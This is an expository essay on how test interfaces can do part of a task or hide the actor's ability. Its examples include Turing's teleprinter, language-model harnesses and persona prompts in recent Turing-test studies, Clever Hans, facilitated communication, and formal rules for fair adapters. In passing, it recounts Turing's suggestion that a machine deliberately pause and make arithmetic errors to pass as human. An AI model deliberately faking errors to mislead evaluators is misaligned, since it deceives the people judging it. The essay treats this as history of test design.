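# Interface restrictions in capability tests: why the link between test and test-taker may pass inputs and outputs but not solve the task

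## What a test interface is and why it must not solve the task

A test interface is everything that carries a task to the test-taker, or actor, and carries the answer back to the scorer. The actor can be a person, an animal, an AI model or a group. In a school exam the interface is a printed sheet and a pen, for a laboratory rat it may be a lever and a lamp, and for an AI model it is software. When testers give one test to different kinds of actors and compare the scores, they often require the interface to pass on questions and answers and do nothing else. If the interface also calculates, stores information or gives advice for the actor, the score partly measures the interface. This rule is easy to apply to pen and paper but hard to apply to AI models, because a model takes a test through several layers of software and evaluators disagree about which layers are part of the model.

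### Turing's teleprinter

The best-known early interface of this kind is a typed link between two rooms. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, the British mathematician Alan Turing (1950) replaced the question of whether machines can think with a game. An interrogator, alone in a room, questions a man and a woman elsewhere and tries to work out which is which. A machine then takes the man's place, and Turing asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often as before. He wanted the players to type their answers so that tone of voice would not help the interrogator. Ideally they would use a teleprinter, which prints in one room what someone types in another, but a go-between could repeat the questions and answers instead.

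In Turing's test, the typed link removes voice, looks, touch and handwriting. Turing wanted to separate physical from intellectual capacities, and he did not want to penalise a machine for doing badly in a beauty contest, or a man for losing a race against an aeroplane. *Turing Tests with Turing Machines*, by Hernández-Orallo, Insa-Cabrera and colleagues, calls this typed link an "intentionally restrictive interaction channel".

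The interrogator can still judge word choice, knowledge, reasoning and jokes, and can notice how long an answer takes and whether it is wrong. In one of Turing's sample exchanges, the interrogator asks for the sum of 34957 and 70764. The player waits about thirty seconds and answers 105621, but the right answer is 105721. Turing expected quick, faultless arithmetic to give a machine away, so he suggested that the machine make mistakes on purpose. The machine has to do this itself, because if the teleprinter inserted the pause and the wrong digit, the machine would get credit for part of the imitation that the teleprinter did.

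Turing also considered information that reaches a player outside the official channel. He took the statistical evidence for telepathy to be overwhelming, compared the situation to a competitor listening with an ear to the wall, and proposed a "telepathy-proof room". Hardly any testers worry about telepathy now, but cues that reach the test-taker outside the official channel without anyone noticing remain a concern.

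### From task to score

Behind the teleprinter is a general picture. There is a task. An encoder puts it into a form the actor can take in, the actor responds, a decoder turns the response into something a scorer can mark, and the scorer marks it. The encoder and decoder together make up the adapter, which is the part of the interface that has to differ from one actor to the next: Braille for a blind candidate, a picture for a chimpanzee, a string of characters for a language model. If *t* is the task and *E*, *A*, *D* and *S* stand for encoder, actor, decoder and scorer, then

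score = *S*(*D*(*A*(*E*(*t*)))).

The scorer sees only the output of *D*, so the score measures the whole chain. To credit the score to *A* alone, a tester needs a separate reason to believe that *E* and *D* did none of the solving. An interface that meets this condition, only passing on and reformatting inputs and outputs, is called a thin interface. The condition matters most for tests like the one Hernández-Orallo and colleagues describe, which is meant for machines, humans, other animals and communities of them. The adapters for such a test have to differ so much that their designers need a formal rule for what an adapter may do.

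Suppose a child takes a mental-arithmetic test on a handheld device. The screen shows Turing's sum, the child types an answer, and the device sends it to the marker. If the screen also shows a running total, a child who cannot add will copy it and get full marks, so the marks measure the device rather than the child's ability. The device can also make a capable child fail. If the answer box has room for only five digits, a child who correctly works out 105721 sends 10572, and the marker records a failure.

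An interface can spoil a comparison in two ways. It can do part of the task for the actor, or it can hide or garble something the actor needs to receive or send. One interface can have both faults, and either fault can affect one actor but not another. For example, a sighted child can read a sum shown only as a photograph, but a program that reads only text cannot.

Interfaces do hinder models in practice. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes an audit of Terminal-Bench, a set of technical computer tasks such as building an operating-system kernel from its source code. A task might ask for a script without saying where to save it, while the automatic checks looked for it in one particular place, so a model could write a working script and still fail. Anthropic advises that when a strong current model fails a task on all of a hundred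 tries, the task is most likely broken. A low score is therefore weak evidence of inability until someone has checked the interface.

Whether a piece of equipment counts as help depends on what the test is for. Using a calculator would be cheating in the child's test, but it did not matter in Turing's explanation of digital computers. He compared them to a human clerk who calculates by following a book of rules, and wrote that the clerk may use a "desk machine" for multiplication and addition, "but this is not important". He was describing the ability to follow any set of rules, so the sums were incidental.

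The test-taker itself may also turn out to be a channel for someone else's intelligence. *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof* (Shieber, 2007) discusses a thought experiment by the philosopher Ned Block, who imagined a machine that stores a sensible reply for every possible turn of every possible conversation of up to an hour. The replies are modelled on those of a fictional Aunt Bertha, and the machine would pass an hour-long Turing test by looking them up. Shieber compares it to the teletype that links the interrogator to the human player, which is "merely the conduit for some other person's intelligence". The intelligence in the stored replies is Aunt Bertha's. Nobody could build such a machine, because the store grows exponentially with the length of the conversation, but smaller versions of the problem are common. When a machine carries out instructions that a person wrote in advance,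 its score may credit it with that person's work.

### The layers around a language model

A language model on its own takes in text and produces more text. The input text, called the prompt, contains the instructions, the question, and any background the tester includes. The model can process only a limited amount of text at once, a limit called its context window. It cannot open a file, run a program, or keep working after it replies unless other software makes that possible.

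That software is the harness. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right*, a glossary from a company that hosts AI models, describes it as the loop that calls the model, handles its requests to use other programs, and decides when to stop. A model running in such a loop is an agent, and people in the field often write this as an equation, agent = model + harness. Anthropic, which treats "scaffold" as another word for the same thing, draws the consequence for testing: whoever evaluates an agent is evaluating the harness and the model together. (Anthropic also uses "evaluation harness" for the separate machinery that hands out tasks and marks the results, which belongs to the tester.)

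Six layers come up often, and each can arguably be counted either as the model's own or as help.

- The prompt states the task. Every actor needs that much, but a prompt that also explains how to solve the task hands over part of the solution.
- Output parsing extracts an answer the scorer can mark from whatever the model wrote. Finding the letter "B" in a paragraph is reformatting; correcting a faulty program on its way to the scorer is programming.
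- Memory is text that the harness stores and later puts back into the context window, or files that the model can reread. Turing counted a clerk's paper and the clerk's memory as parts of one store, which favours treating notes as the actor's own, but if the harness picks what is worth keeping, the model has not made that choice.
- Tools are programs the model may call during the test, such as a calculator, a code interpreter or a search engine. Knowing when to call one and what to ask it is the model's skill, while the calculation or the search result comes from outside.
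- Repeated attempts let the model try a task several times and count the best try. The model produced every attempt, though it may have had no idea which was right.
- Other models can take over parts of the task or check the first model's work. They are all inside the boundary if the actor is a team, and they are help if the score is going to appear under one model's name.

The scoring rule for repeated attempts can greatly change a model's score. Suppose a model solves a task on 75% of tries, and the tries are independent. The chance that it succeeds three times out of three is 0.75³, or about 42%, an example Anthropic gives. The chance that it succeeds at least once in three tries is 1 − 0.25³, or about 98%. Evaluators call the second kind of figure pass@k, where k is the number of tries. So the same model could score 42%, 75% or 98% on the same task. If the scorer picks out the successful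 try, the model doesn't have to recognise the right answer itself, which for some tasks is much of the difficulty.

Memory is perhaps the layer where intuitions are least settled. Nobody objects when a person brings a lifetime of memories to an exam. A model keeps what it learned in training, but during a test it can hold new information only in its context window. *Agent Harness*, an unsigned documentation page and not a strong authority, proposes files as the remedy, because the model can read data from them and store intermediate results that outlast a single session. The page also says that harnesses exist because each component closes a gap between what a model can do natively and what an agent has to do in practice. If so, a tester who wants to know what the model can do natively has a reason to remove those components.

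The opposite case is that some companies design and optimise a particular model and harness together, as Hugging Face notes of coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex. Harnesses also run during training, and the model learns from the results of many such runs. A model may therefore do worse outside the harness it was trained in, for reasons that have little to do with ability. But two products built on the same model can behave very differently because their harnesses differ, and changing only the harness can change a model's score on coding tests. Testers can defend either boundary if they report which one they used.

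### What one instruction did to a Turing test

Some prompt is unavoidable, so the prompt looks like the most harmless of these layers. In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, the cognitive scientists Jones and Bergen (2026) measured how much difference a prompt can make, in an experiment whose first results circulated in 2025. In their version of Turing's game, an interrogator used a split screen to exchange text messages with a person and an AI system at the same time for up to five minutes, and then said which was the human.

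The players were 126 students at the University of California San Diego and 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each played eight rounds, four as interrogator and four as the human witness. After exclusions, 1,023 games remained, with a median length of eight messages. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B were each tested with and without an instruction to adopt the persona of a young, introverted person who knows internet culture and uses slang. For comparison, the study also included GPT-4o without the persona and ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s.

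A system's win rate is the share of its games in which the interrogator judged it to be the human. At 50%, the interrogators do no better than chance.

| Model and players | Without persona | With persona |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, all games | 36% | 73% |
| GPT-4.5, students | 28% | 69% |
| GPT-4.5, Prolific | 42% | 76% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, all games | 38% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, students | 26% | 45% |
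| LLaMa-3.1-405B, Prolific | 47% | 65% |

With the persona, interrogators chose GPT-4.5 over a real person nearly three-quarters of the time. Without the persona, the model itself was unchanged, but it did not do significantly better than ELIZA, which won 23% of its games.

Even the prompt without a persona said that the model was about to take part in a Turing test and should convince the interrogator that it was human. It also included the instructions given to the human players, a description of the chat window, news from after the model's training, and local facts, such as current psychology courses for the student games. Most of this made up for differences the test was not meant to measure. Students would know which courses were running, for example, but that information would be missing from the training of a model completed months earlier. The software also delayed each AI message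 for a short time that depended on message length. The interface therefore did a small part of the imitation for every AI system in the study, since the models did not have to produce anything like Turing's thirty-second pause themselves.

The persona instruction is harder to classify. Jones and Bergen argue that needing it does not undermine the result, because every AI system requires programming or instruction of some kind. They point out that a language model with no prompt would fail for the trivial reason that it would admit to being an AI. They add that developers could train the same behaviour into the model instead of prompting for it, and that this would hardly change the conclusion.

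The point about training does show that the line between prompt and model depends partly on where engineers choose to store an instruction, but it does not show that the model came up with the persona. Jones and Bergen had tried five prompts and seven models beforehand and kept the persona that worked best, so the instruction came from their own search. They accept that the gap is significant, and suggest that even very capable models could not easily infer which behaviour would look human. Bergen told UC San Diego's news service, in *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, that the models can appear human-like but are perhaps less able to work out what that would take. Deciding what to imitate seems to be part of the task in a test of imitation, and here the researchers did some of the deciding.

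A later round with fifteen-minute games used GPT-5 in place of GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had retired. GPT-5 won 59% of its games, LLaMa-3.1-405B 56% and ELIZA 17%. The longer games address the complaint that five minutes is too short. But both language models had the persona in every game, so the round doesn't show how much GPT-5 needed it.

A much smaller study found a prompt effect with a different model. In *The Turing Test is More Relevant Than Ever*, Rahimov, Zamler and Azaria (2025) tested Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model, with and without instructions to behave like a person with quirks, typos and changes of mind. In a two-minute version with a single chat, 68% of testers identified the AI when it had no such instructions and 44% when it did. In a stricter five-minute version, the tester chatted with a person and the AI side by side, and both humans earned a bonus for a correct verdict.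 In that version, 93% of testers identified the AI when it had no such instructions and 71% when it did. The instructions lowered the identification rate by 22 to 24 percentage points, and the rate was 25 to 27 points higher in the stricter version. Each group had only 29 to 41 testers, and the two versions differed in length, pay and screening as well as in the number of chat windows, so it is impossible to say which change mattered.

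Rahimov and colleagues are stricter about prompts than Jones and Bergen. They object that an earlier online game, which gave the AI ready-made personalities, slang and deliberate delays, tested strategies of deception and missed the AI's raw ability to hold a human-like conversation. They also doubt the San Diego set-up, in which players switched between roles, had no bonus for accuracy, and correctly identified even ELIZA only about three times in four. Those faults could inflate every AI win rate in the table, but they would not easily explain the difference between two versions of the same model, since both faced the same pool of players under the same rules.

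### Three questions for every case

Disputes of this kind are easier to follow if you ask what the testers wanted to measure, where they drew the boundary of the actor, and whether they drew it in the same place for every actor.

People run capability tests for different purposes. According to *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025), developers and regulators use them to decide whether a system is safe to deploy, and organisations that might adopt a system use them to see whether it can automate particular tasks. A firm that plans to run a model with a search engine and a file store should test it with both, because it will rely on the combination. A researcher who wants to compare the model's reasoning with a person's may have to remove both. Jones and Bergen eventually described their own test as one of humanlikeness more than intelligence.

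Unaided capability is what an actor achieves when nothing outside its stated boundary does part of the task, so the phrase has no definite meaning until someone states the boundary. Jones and Bergen stated theirs by treating each combination of model and prompt as a separate AI witness, which puts the persona inside the boundary. General standards are still limited. NIST, the US standards agency, sought comments until the end of March 2026 on a draft guide to automated tests of language models. Its notice, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, described consistent practices as only beginning to emerge. NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, left tests of agents out of its own best-practice document, saying that they raise additional questions, including how to design the harness.

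The persona experiment's main weakness is that the models and the human players did not get the same instructions. Both received the instructions written for human players, but in the version that won, the model was also told what sort of person to be. Jones and Bergen raise the possibility that people might have equalled the model's win rate if they too had been told to play an introverted nineteen-year-old who uses slang, but they did not test this.

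## Clever Hans and facilitated communication: when the interface gave the answers

Jones and Bergen chose their persona prompt, so they knew what it added to the model. An interface can also supply part of an answer without anyone intending or noticing it. The best-known example is Clever Hans, a horse that appeared to do arithmetic in a Berlin courtyard in 1904.

### The horse and his questioners

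Hans's owner, a former mathematics teacher named von Osten, had spent about four years training him. The horse tapped out numbers with his right forefoot, nodded for yes and shook his head for no. When someone asked him for two-fifths plus a half, he tapped nine and then ten. He also seemed to spell German words and recognise musical tones, using number codes for letters and notes. Von Osten charged no admission, and Hans answered some visitors even when von Osten was away. In September 1904 a group of thirteen men, including a circus manager, looked for tricks and found none.

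Hans was the actor, and the person questioning him was the interface. To find out whether the questioner did more than ask the question and count the taps, the psychologist Oskar Pfungst compared trials in which the questioner knew the answer with trials in which the questioner did not (*Clever Hans*, 1911). To test reading, he had someone show the horse a number card that no person present could see. To test addition, von Osten whispered one number in the horse's ear and Pfungst whispered another, so only Hans heard both.

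| Task | Correct when the questioner knew the answer | Correct when the questioner did not |
|---|---|---|
| Reading number cards | 98% of 42 | 8% of 49 |
| Finding a named word among placards | 14 of 14 | 0 of 12 |
| Adding two whispered numbers | 29 of 31 | 3 of 31 |
| Counting balls on a frame | 8 of 8 | 0 of 8 |

Pfungst mixed the two kinds of trial, so a tired or stubborn horse should have done badly at both. A spelling test also makes it hard to believe von Osten's explanation, which was that Hans could tell when a questioner didn't know the answer, lost respect for that person and played about. Hans spelled by tapping the row and column of each letter in a table. When Pfungst first asked for three short words, he knew the places of only two letters, "a" and "s", and Hans got those right and every other letter wrong. Loss of respect would hardly explain why Hans got only those two letters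 right. Pfungst then looked up the letters of three more words, and Hans tapped all 32 numbers without a mistake.

So the answers depended on the questioner's knowledge, but that did not explain how the knowledge reached the horse. Pfungst fitted Hans with blinders 15 centimetres square. Hans answered correctly in two of the 35 trials (6%) in which he certainly could not see the questioner, and in 89% of the 56 trials in which he could. In the other 11 trials, the observers were unsure whether he had glimpsed the questioner.

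Smaller blinders had made Hans look much more capable. With those, the observers were unsure whether he could see in 39 of 108 trials, and he answered 72% of those 39 correctly. Von Osten counted the doubtful trials as ones in which the horse could not see, so Hans appeared to be right in about half of his "unseeing" trials. That looks like good evidence that he didn't need to see anyone. A barrier that works only some of the time can be worse than no barrier, because people trust the result.

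Pfungst spotted the signal by watching von Osten. After asking a question, people leaned forward slightly to look at the hoof, and Hans began to tap. When the count reached the number they expected, they relaxed, their heads rose a little, and Hans stopped. Pfungst could now produce the answers at will. If he stooped to write a note, Hans started tapping without any question. If he asked for three plus four and kept still until the fourteenth tap, Hans tapped fourteen. He once asked how many angles a hexagon has and got 6, then 2, then 27, depending on the number he had in mind.

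Pfungst also took the horse's place in the laboratory, where 25 people each thought of a number while he tapped with his hand and watched them for a sign to stop. All but two made the same kind of head movement, seldom as much as a millimetre, and nobody worked out what he was watching. Pfungst had made these movements himself for some time before he noticed them. Neither honest questioners nor an audience looking for cheats could therefore rule out cueing. Hans could not do arithmetic, but he had a remarkable ability to see movements that the circus manager had missed.

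Another experiment gave Hans two possible sources for the answer. Pfungst and his senior colleague Carl Stumpf stood side by side, each thinking of a different number. In ten trials Hans always tapped Pfungst's number, whether it was the larger or the smaller. When Pfungst walked away, Hans tapped Stumpf's number.

### A hand on the keyboard

Nearly ninety years later, researchers in New York State used the same kind of competition to test facilitated communication. In this technique, a facilitator supports the hand, wrist or elbow of a person with a severe disability while the person types or points at letters. The facilitator is supposed to be an adapter on the output side, steadying a movement the person has already chosen.

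Facilitated communication came from Australia, and Douglas Biklen of Syracuse University promoted it in the United States. He argued that many autistic people who could not speak were intelligent but could not control their bodies. Frontline's 1993 documentary *Prisoners of Silence* shows why the technique excited people, since pupils whom teachers had regarded as profoundly disabled seemed to be writing poetry and doing algebra. It also features Howard Shane, who ran a centre at Boston Children's Hospital that built communication equipment. His patients could operate a computer alone by moving an eyebrow or puffing on a straw, and he asked why autistic people should need someone to hold their hands.

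Staff at the O.D. Heck Center in Schenectady had adopted facilitated communication enthusiastically and hoped a test would convince the doubters. Wheeler, Jacobson, Paglieri and Schwartz (1993) selected the 12 most competent users in the Center's autism programme and 9 facilitators. Their abstract, reprinted by SUNY Cortland, describes three conditions. In one, the participant saw a picture of a familiar object and typed its name with a facilitator who had not seen the picture. In another, the participant typed without physical help. In the third, the participant and facilitator each saw a picture, sometimes the same one and sometimes a different one.

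When the participant and facilitator saw different pictures, every correct name typed was for the picture the facilitator saw. If the participant saw a key and the facilitator saw a cup, for example, the typed answer might be "cup" but was never "key". The participants also could not do the task without a facilitator. *Do Critics of FC "Presume Lack of Competence"?*, a detailed account on a website opposed to the technique, adds that judges reviewed 180 trials and found no clear correct response to the participant's own picture.

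The result surprised the staff. Marion Pitsas, a speech pathologist who had helped bring the technique to the centre, had already heard about facilitator influence in Australian studies. She assumed her team was safe because it laid its letter boards on the table, which she thought made it harder for a facilitator to steer. "Well, I was dead wrong," she said afterwards (NZ Skeptics, *Has FC Changed since the early 1990s?*, 2025).

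In a second study from 1993, Eberlin, McConnachie and colleagues checked whether more practice would help. The 21 participants took a test before and after 20 hours of training, and their facilitators could not see or hear the test questions. Some facilitators had reported new abilities in participants during the training, but no participant showed unexpected literacy on the test.

Saloviita, Leppänen and Ojalammi (2014) tested 11 pupils in two Finnish schools. When the facilitators knew the answer, more than 80% of the typed responses were correct. When the facilitators had no information or different information, 3 of 182 responses were correct. Two of the pupils could type by themselves and got some tasks right alone but were consistently wrong with an uninformed facilitator, so for them facilitation hid real ability as well as creating a false appearance of it.

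Earlier reviews had concluded that facilitators were the source of the messages. Hemsley, Bryant and colleagues searched for later experiments on who writes the messages and found none, as they report in *Systematic review of facilitated communication 2014–2018 finds no new evidence*. Six of the eight reviewers also sat on the committee that drafted the 2018 position of the American Speech-Language-Hearing Association (ASHA), so the review and the position are not independent. However, the experiments behind both came from many separate teams over two decades.

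ASHA's *Facilitated Communication* (2018) calls facilitated communication a "discredited technique that should not be used". It takes a stronger position than the 1995 statement, partly because of the harm that false messages can do, including false allegations of sexual abuse. It does not apply to people who type independently. Hemsley and colleagues counted at least 19 professional and advocacy organisations that had warned against the technique.

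### What defenders reply

Some defenders say that a naming test is unfair to autistic people, who may struggle to find a particular word, especially under pressure. That difficulty could explain a blank or a wrong answer, but not how someone types the name of a picture that only the facilitator has seen. The O.D. Heck participants also typed plenty, including spontaneous messages between tasks, but the typing was unintelligible, unrelated to their own pictures, or about the facilitator's picture.

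The complaint about hostile testers fits these studies badly too. The O.D. Heck facilitators believed in the technique and told participants that the purpose was to prove it was real. They let participants get used to the room, chose everyday objects, kept sessions short and gave breaks. *Controlled Studies*, a list of experiments compiled by the technique's critics, notes that the Finnish tests resembled ordinary therapy sessions in familiar surroundings. The Finnish facilitators often departed from the technique's guidelines, for instance by not making sure that the pupil looked at the keyboard, and it isn't clear whether that affected the scores. But they had the same habits when they knew the answers, and then they got most of them right.

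Defenders also cite the typed messages as evidence. In the Frontline film, Biklen explains the need for physical support by quoting a user who had typed that the support slowed him down. This assumes that the user wrote the message, which is what the experiments were testing. Hemsley and colleagues make the same criticism of three recent interview studies, which analysed typed answers without checking who had produced them.

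Some newer studies look for the disabled person's contribution in other ways. Faure, Legou and Gepner (2021), in *Evidence of Authorship on Messages in Facilitated Communication*, used motion sensors in a case report and argued that the disabled person and the helper produce messages jointly. *Individuals with developmental disabilities make their own stylistic contributions to text* looks for personal style in the writing. A 2020 eye-tracking study, discussed in *Critiques of Pro FC Articles*, followed nine autistic people as they pointed to letters on a board held up by a helper. They looked at most of the letters they pointed to. This makes blind pointing less likely, but a person following a cue would also look at the right letter.

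The Autistic Self Advocacy Network (ASAN) opposed ASHA's position because it presumes that no user's messages are their own, and because ASHA had not developed it with autistic self-advocates. The experiments do not show that any participant had nothing to say or no other way to say it. But they give strong reason to distrust a facilitated message until that facilitator and user have passed a test together, and the test is not difficult to run.

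### Giving the interface different information

Hemsley and colleagues describe shielding each party from what the other has seen or heard as the gold standard. A tester can apply the same reasoning to any test in which the actor and the interface can receive information separately.

1. Give the actor and the interface the same information, to check that the arrangement can produce right answers at all.
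2. Give the information to the actor alone. If accuracy collapses, the interface was probably contributing, although stress or a faulty channel could have the same effect.
3. Give the actor one item and the interface another, and see whose item appears in the answer. If the interface's item keeps appearing, stress and a faulty channel no longer explain the result.
4. Mix the conditions in one session, so that tiredness and mood affect them equally, and have someone who does not know which item went where mark the answers.

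The set of possible answers has to be large, because a facilitator who hasn't seen the picture can still guess. If there are *n* equally likely pictures and the facilitator knows the set, a guess is right 1/*n* of the time, which is a third of the time with three pictures and a twentieth with twenty. In an Italian study of five autistic people by Schiavo, Tressoldi and Martinez (2005), about half of the answers were acceptable even though the facilitators had been out of the room when the material was presented. The study did not report whether the facilitators knew the pool of items, or make clear who judged the answers, so the result is hard to compare with chance.

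Bystanders can also leak the answers. Pfungst once asked Hans for the weekdays of 14 dates without working them out himself, and the horse got four right. The stable keeper, who was watching, turned out to know those four. Hans failed on more distant dates, whose weekdays the keeper did not know.

This method detects when an answer comes from the interface's own information or a guess, but it misses an interface that improves the actor's own signals. Suppose a participant who was shown a picture of a dog types "dg", and a helper who was shown a cat adds the missing "o". The answer matches the participant's picture, so the pair passes, although the helper did some of the spelling. If the answer were a whole sentence, the helper might be doing most of the writing. *Mixed Messages*, a philosophical article on facilitated communication, therefore treats control of the output and access to feedback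 separately from accuracy. A person who can read the finished sentence and reject it has a stronger claim to being its author than one who cannot.

The same gap appears on the input side. The handheld device that shows a child a running total along with the sum has no separate information that could appear in the child's answers and reveal its role. If the tester changes the sum, the total changes too, so the child's answer will always match the sum the child received. Any interface that has to carry the task can work on it in this way, and the tester cannot withhold the task from the interface without also withholding it from the actor. To detect this kind of help, the tester can replace the actor with a trivial one that cannot do the task and check whether the answers are still right.

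## One test for people and machines: the search for a formal rule

A tester can run that check only once an interface exists. Giving one test to people, apes and programs requires a different interface for each, so the tester also needs a rule to follow while designing them. José Hernández-Orallo of the Polytechnic University of Valencia, David Dowe of Monash University and several colleagues faced this problem around 2010, when they tried to build a single intelligence test for any kind of actor.

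### One task, many interfaces

Their work grew out of an earlier definition. In *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2006) wanted a measure that did not depend on particular senses or hardware, and defined intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. They also needed a way to tell the actor its goal. Since a dog can't follow spoken instructions as a person can, they added a reward channel, which carries only a number showing how well the actor is doing. The actor repeatedly observes something, acts and receives a reward, and has to work out what earns it. This format suits very different actors because an adapter can turn the number into food, a coloured light or a value in a program.

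Nobody could administer Legg and Hutter's measure, because it adds up performance over infinitely many environments. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe (2010) designed a finite version and called it an anytime test, because the tester can stop at any moment and still have an estimate. It starts with a very simple exercise that lasts a microsecond. Each later exercise lasts 1.5 times as long as the one before, so after about 35 of them a person has more than a second to respond. The difficulty rises when the test-taker earns positive rewards and falls when it earns negative ones. A fast program and a slow person can therefore take the same test, and the tester doesn't have to guess their speed or ability in advance.

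### Twenty people and a learning program

In *Comparing humans and AI agents* (2011), Insa-Cabrera, Dowe and colleagues tried a simplified prototype, without the adaptive timing, on one program, Q-learning, and 20 doctoral students, researchers and teaching staff from a university department. Q-learning is a standard method that keeps a table of the reward it expects from each action in each situation and adjusts the table after every step.

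Each of the seven exercises took place in a network of three to nine cells. The player shared the network with two figures called Good and Evil, which moved in repeating patterns. Good left positive rewards in the cells it visited, and Evil left negative ones. The player could see where both figures were but had to work out from the rewards which was which. Each exercise lasted 20 to 80 steps. Together they had 350 steps, which took a person about 20 minutes. The score was the average reward per step, on a scale from −1 to 1.

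People and the Q-learning program did the same kind of exercise through different interfaces. The program received a description of each cell's contents. People saw coloured squares and chose their moves with a mouse, and a green circle with an upward arrow or a red circle with a downward arrow showed the reward. The designers wanted rewards to be easy to read so that people would not score lower because the screen confused them. They also avoided symbols that would give people a clue, such as a skull and crossbones for Evil.

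Q-learning averaged 0.259 and the people averaged 0.237, a difference that was not statistically significant (P = 0.506). The published statistics imply a 95% confidence interval from about 0.05 in the people's favour to about 0.09 in Q-learning's favour, so the two were not necessarily equal, but a large gap in either direction is unlikely. Both did worse when the patterns were more complex, with a correlation between complexity and reward of −0.44 for Q-learning and −0.26 for people.

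Insa-Cabrera and colleagues did not consider Q-learning very intelligent, so they took the program's result as evidence that the test was not general enough, rather than that the program was as intelligent as a university lecturer. They had also chosen the program's two settings by trying 400 combinations for 1,000 sessions each, whereas the people started from a page of instructions. Good and Evil did not react to the player, and simple patterns were common. Insa-Cabrera, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues (2012), in *The ANYNT Project Intelligence Test Λone*, added that the exercises were unrelated, so people could not use in one what they had learned in another.

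People normally judge an instrument by whether it gets an obvious case right. A thermometer that gives the same reading in ice and in steam is broken. But if testers reject every result that contradicts what they already believe about two actors, they can't learn anything new from the test about which is more intelligent. The experiment also could not show whether the fault lay in the exercises or in the screen, because the people used only one screen. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues later described such prototypes as useful for comparing systems of the same kind but problematic for comparing people with programs. In *Twenty Years Beyond the Turing Test*, Hernández-Orallo (2020) wrote that two decades of tests and definitions of this family had been adopted very little in practice.

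### No information added, none hidden

The project's rule about interfaces is useful even if its intelligence test was not. In *On the universality of cognitive tests*, Dowe and Hernández-Orallo (2013) keep the task identical for every test-taker and adapt the interface to each one. They propose that a fair interface neither adds information about the task nor hides any.

In earlier work, they had expressed this idea as a bijection, or one-to-one mapping, in which each state of the task has exactly one display and no two states share a display. If *x* is the task and φ(*x*) is what the actor sees, then an inverse mapping φ⁻¹ recovers the task exactly: φ⁻¹(φ(*x*)) = *x*.

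The same condition can apply to answers sent back to the scorer, where it rules out some of the faults in earlier cases. An answer box that holds only five digits breaks the condition because it turns two different answers, 105721 and 105729, into 10572. A facilitator who types the name of a picture that only the facilitator saw also breaks it, because the output then depends on something other than the participant's answer.

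But an interface can satisfy the rule and still solve the task. Suppose the task is to find the prime factors of 8,633, which are 89 and 97. Every whole number above 1 has only one prime factorisation, so the number 8,633 and the pair (89, 97) determine each other. An adapter that shows the pair instead of the number therefore neither adds nor hides information in the mathematical sense. But it has done the factoring, and an actor that knows nothing about primes can copy the pair and get full marks.

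Turning the pair into the number takes one multiplication, but recovering the pair by trying each prime in turn takes 24 divisions, because 89 is the 24th prime. Adding two digits to the number can make that search seven times as long, because there are 168 primes below 1,000, while the multiplication hardly gets harder. If the task were multiplication, an adapter that showed 8,633 would be the unfair one.

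The handheld device that showed a child a running total has the same fault. A display showing a sum and its total still corresponds to exactly one sum. An adapter can even print a worked answer under every question and remain one-to-one, because the question is still readable.

A one-to-one mapping can also make a task too hard. If an adapter scrambles a question with a reversible code, all the information is still there, but an actor without the key can't use it. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo give a milder example from their own test, which they could show as a string of characters or as a picture. The two versions contain the same information, and a computer can easily convert one into the other, but the researchers expect people to score much better with the picture.

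What the actor already knows also matters. Swapping a plain square for a skull and crossbones is a bijection, because it replaces one symbol with another. The swap would make no difference to Q-learning, but most people would infer from the skull which figure to avoid. The designers were right to exclude the skull, but they had to use their knowledge of people to do so, because a rule that required only a bijection would have allowed it.

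Dowe and Hernández-Orallo saw part of the problem. They note that a bijection may take computation, so "the mapping must have some other constraints", but they do not say what those constraints are.

### Why a waterfall does not play chess

Computer scientists have faced a similar difficulty in complexity theory, the study of how much time and memory problems require. They compare two problems with a reduction, a method that turns a question of one kind into one of another, gives it to a solver and converts the answer back. In a test, an encoder and decoder do these conversions for the actor. A reduction is useless for comparing problems if it does all the solving.

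The computer scientist Scott Aaronson explains why in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011), using a philosophers' argument about waterfalls. The water can start in a huge number of states, and the laws of physics take each one to its own end state. Someone could label each starting state with a chess position and the resulting end state with a good move in that position. Under this labelling, the waterfall plays chess. Some philosophers concluded that what a system computes depends entirely on how an observer interprets it.

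Aaronson replies by imagining someone using the waterfall to play chess. The player would have to convert the chess position into a starting state of the water, let the water fall, and convert the end state into a move. To write labels that give good moves, somebody has to work out the good moves first. Aaronson conjectures that for any chess program that consults a waterfall, an equally good program can do without it, using similar time and memory. He has not proved this, and says that certainty would require detailed knowledge of the physics and of how the states are encoded. But it would be very surprising if the water helped.

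The same difficulty arose when computer scientists wanted to identify the hardest problems in P. P is the class of problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, which means the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. A problem would count as one of the hardest if every other problem in P reduces to it. This definition is useless if the reduction may itself use polynomial time, because the reduction can then solve the original problem directly and ignore the solver. Every problem in P would therefore count as one of the hardest.

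A common remedy is to limit the reduction's working memory to an amount that grows only with the logarithm of the input length. For an input of a million symbols, that is about 20 bits, or a small multiple of 20. This is enough to track a position in the input but far too little to copy the input. Aaronson argues more generally that calling two computations equivalent is meaningful only if a method too weak to solve either problem can translate between them.

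For a capability test, this suggests that the encoder and decoder should be too weak to do the task. An adapter that puts a sum into Braille can look up each character in a fixed table. But the adapter that shows prime factors has to search for them, which is the task being tested.

This idea is hard to apply directly because complexity theory deals with infinite families of questions, while a test has a limited number. An adapter can easily store the answers to 50 fixed questions. Aaronson discusses a similar problem with chess. Perfect play on a standard board takes a fixed number of steps, perhaps 10⁶⁰, so a theory about how the number of steps grows doesn't directly apply. Testers can avoid this problem by fixing the adapter first and then drawing the questions at random from a family too large to store.

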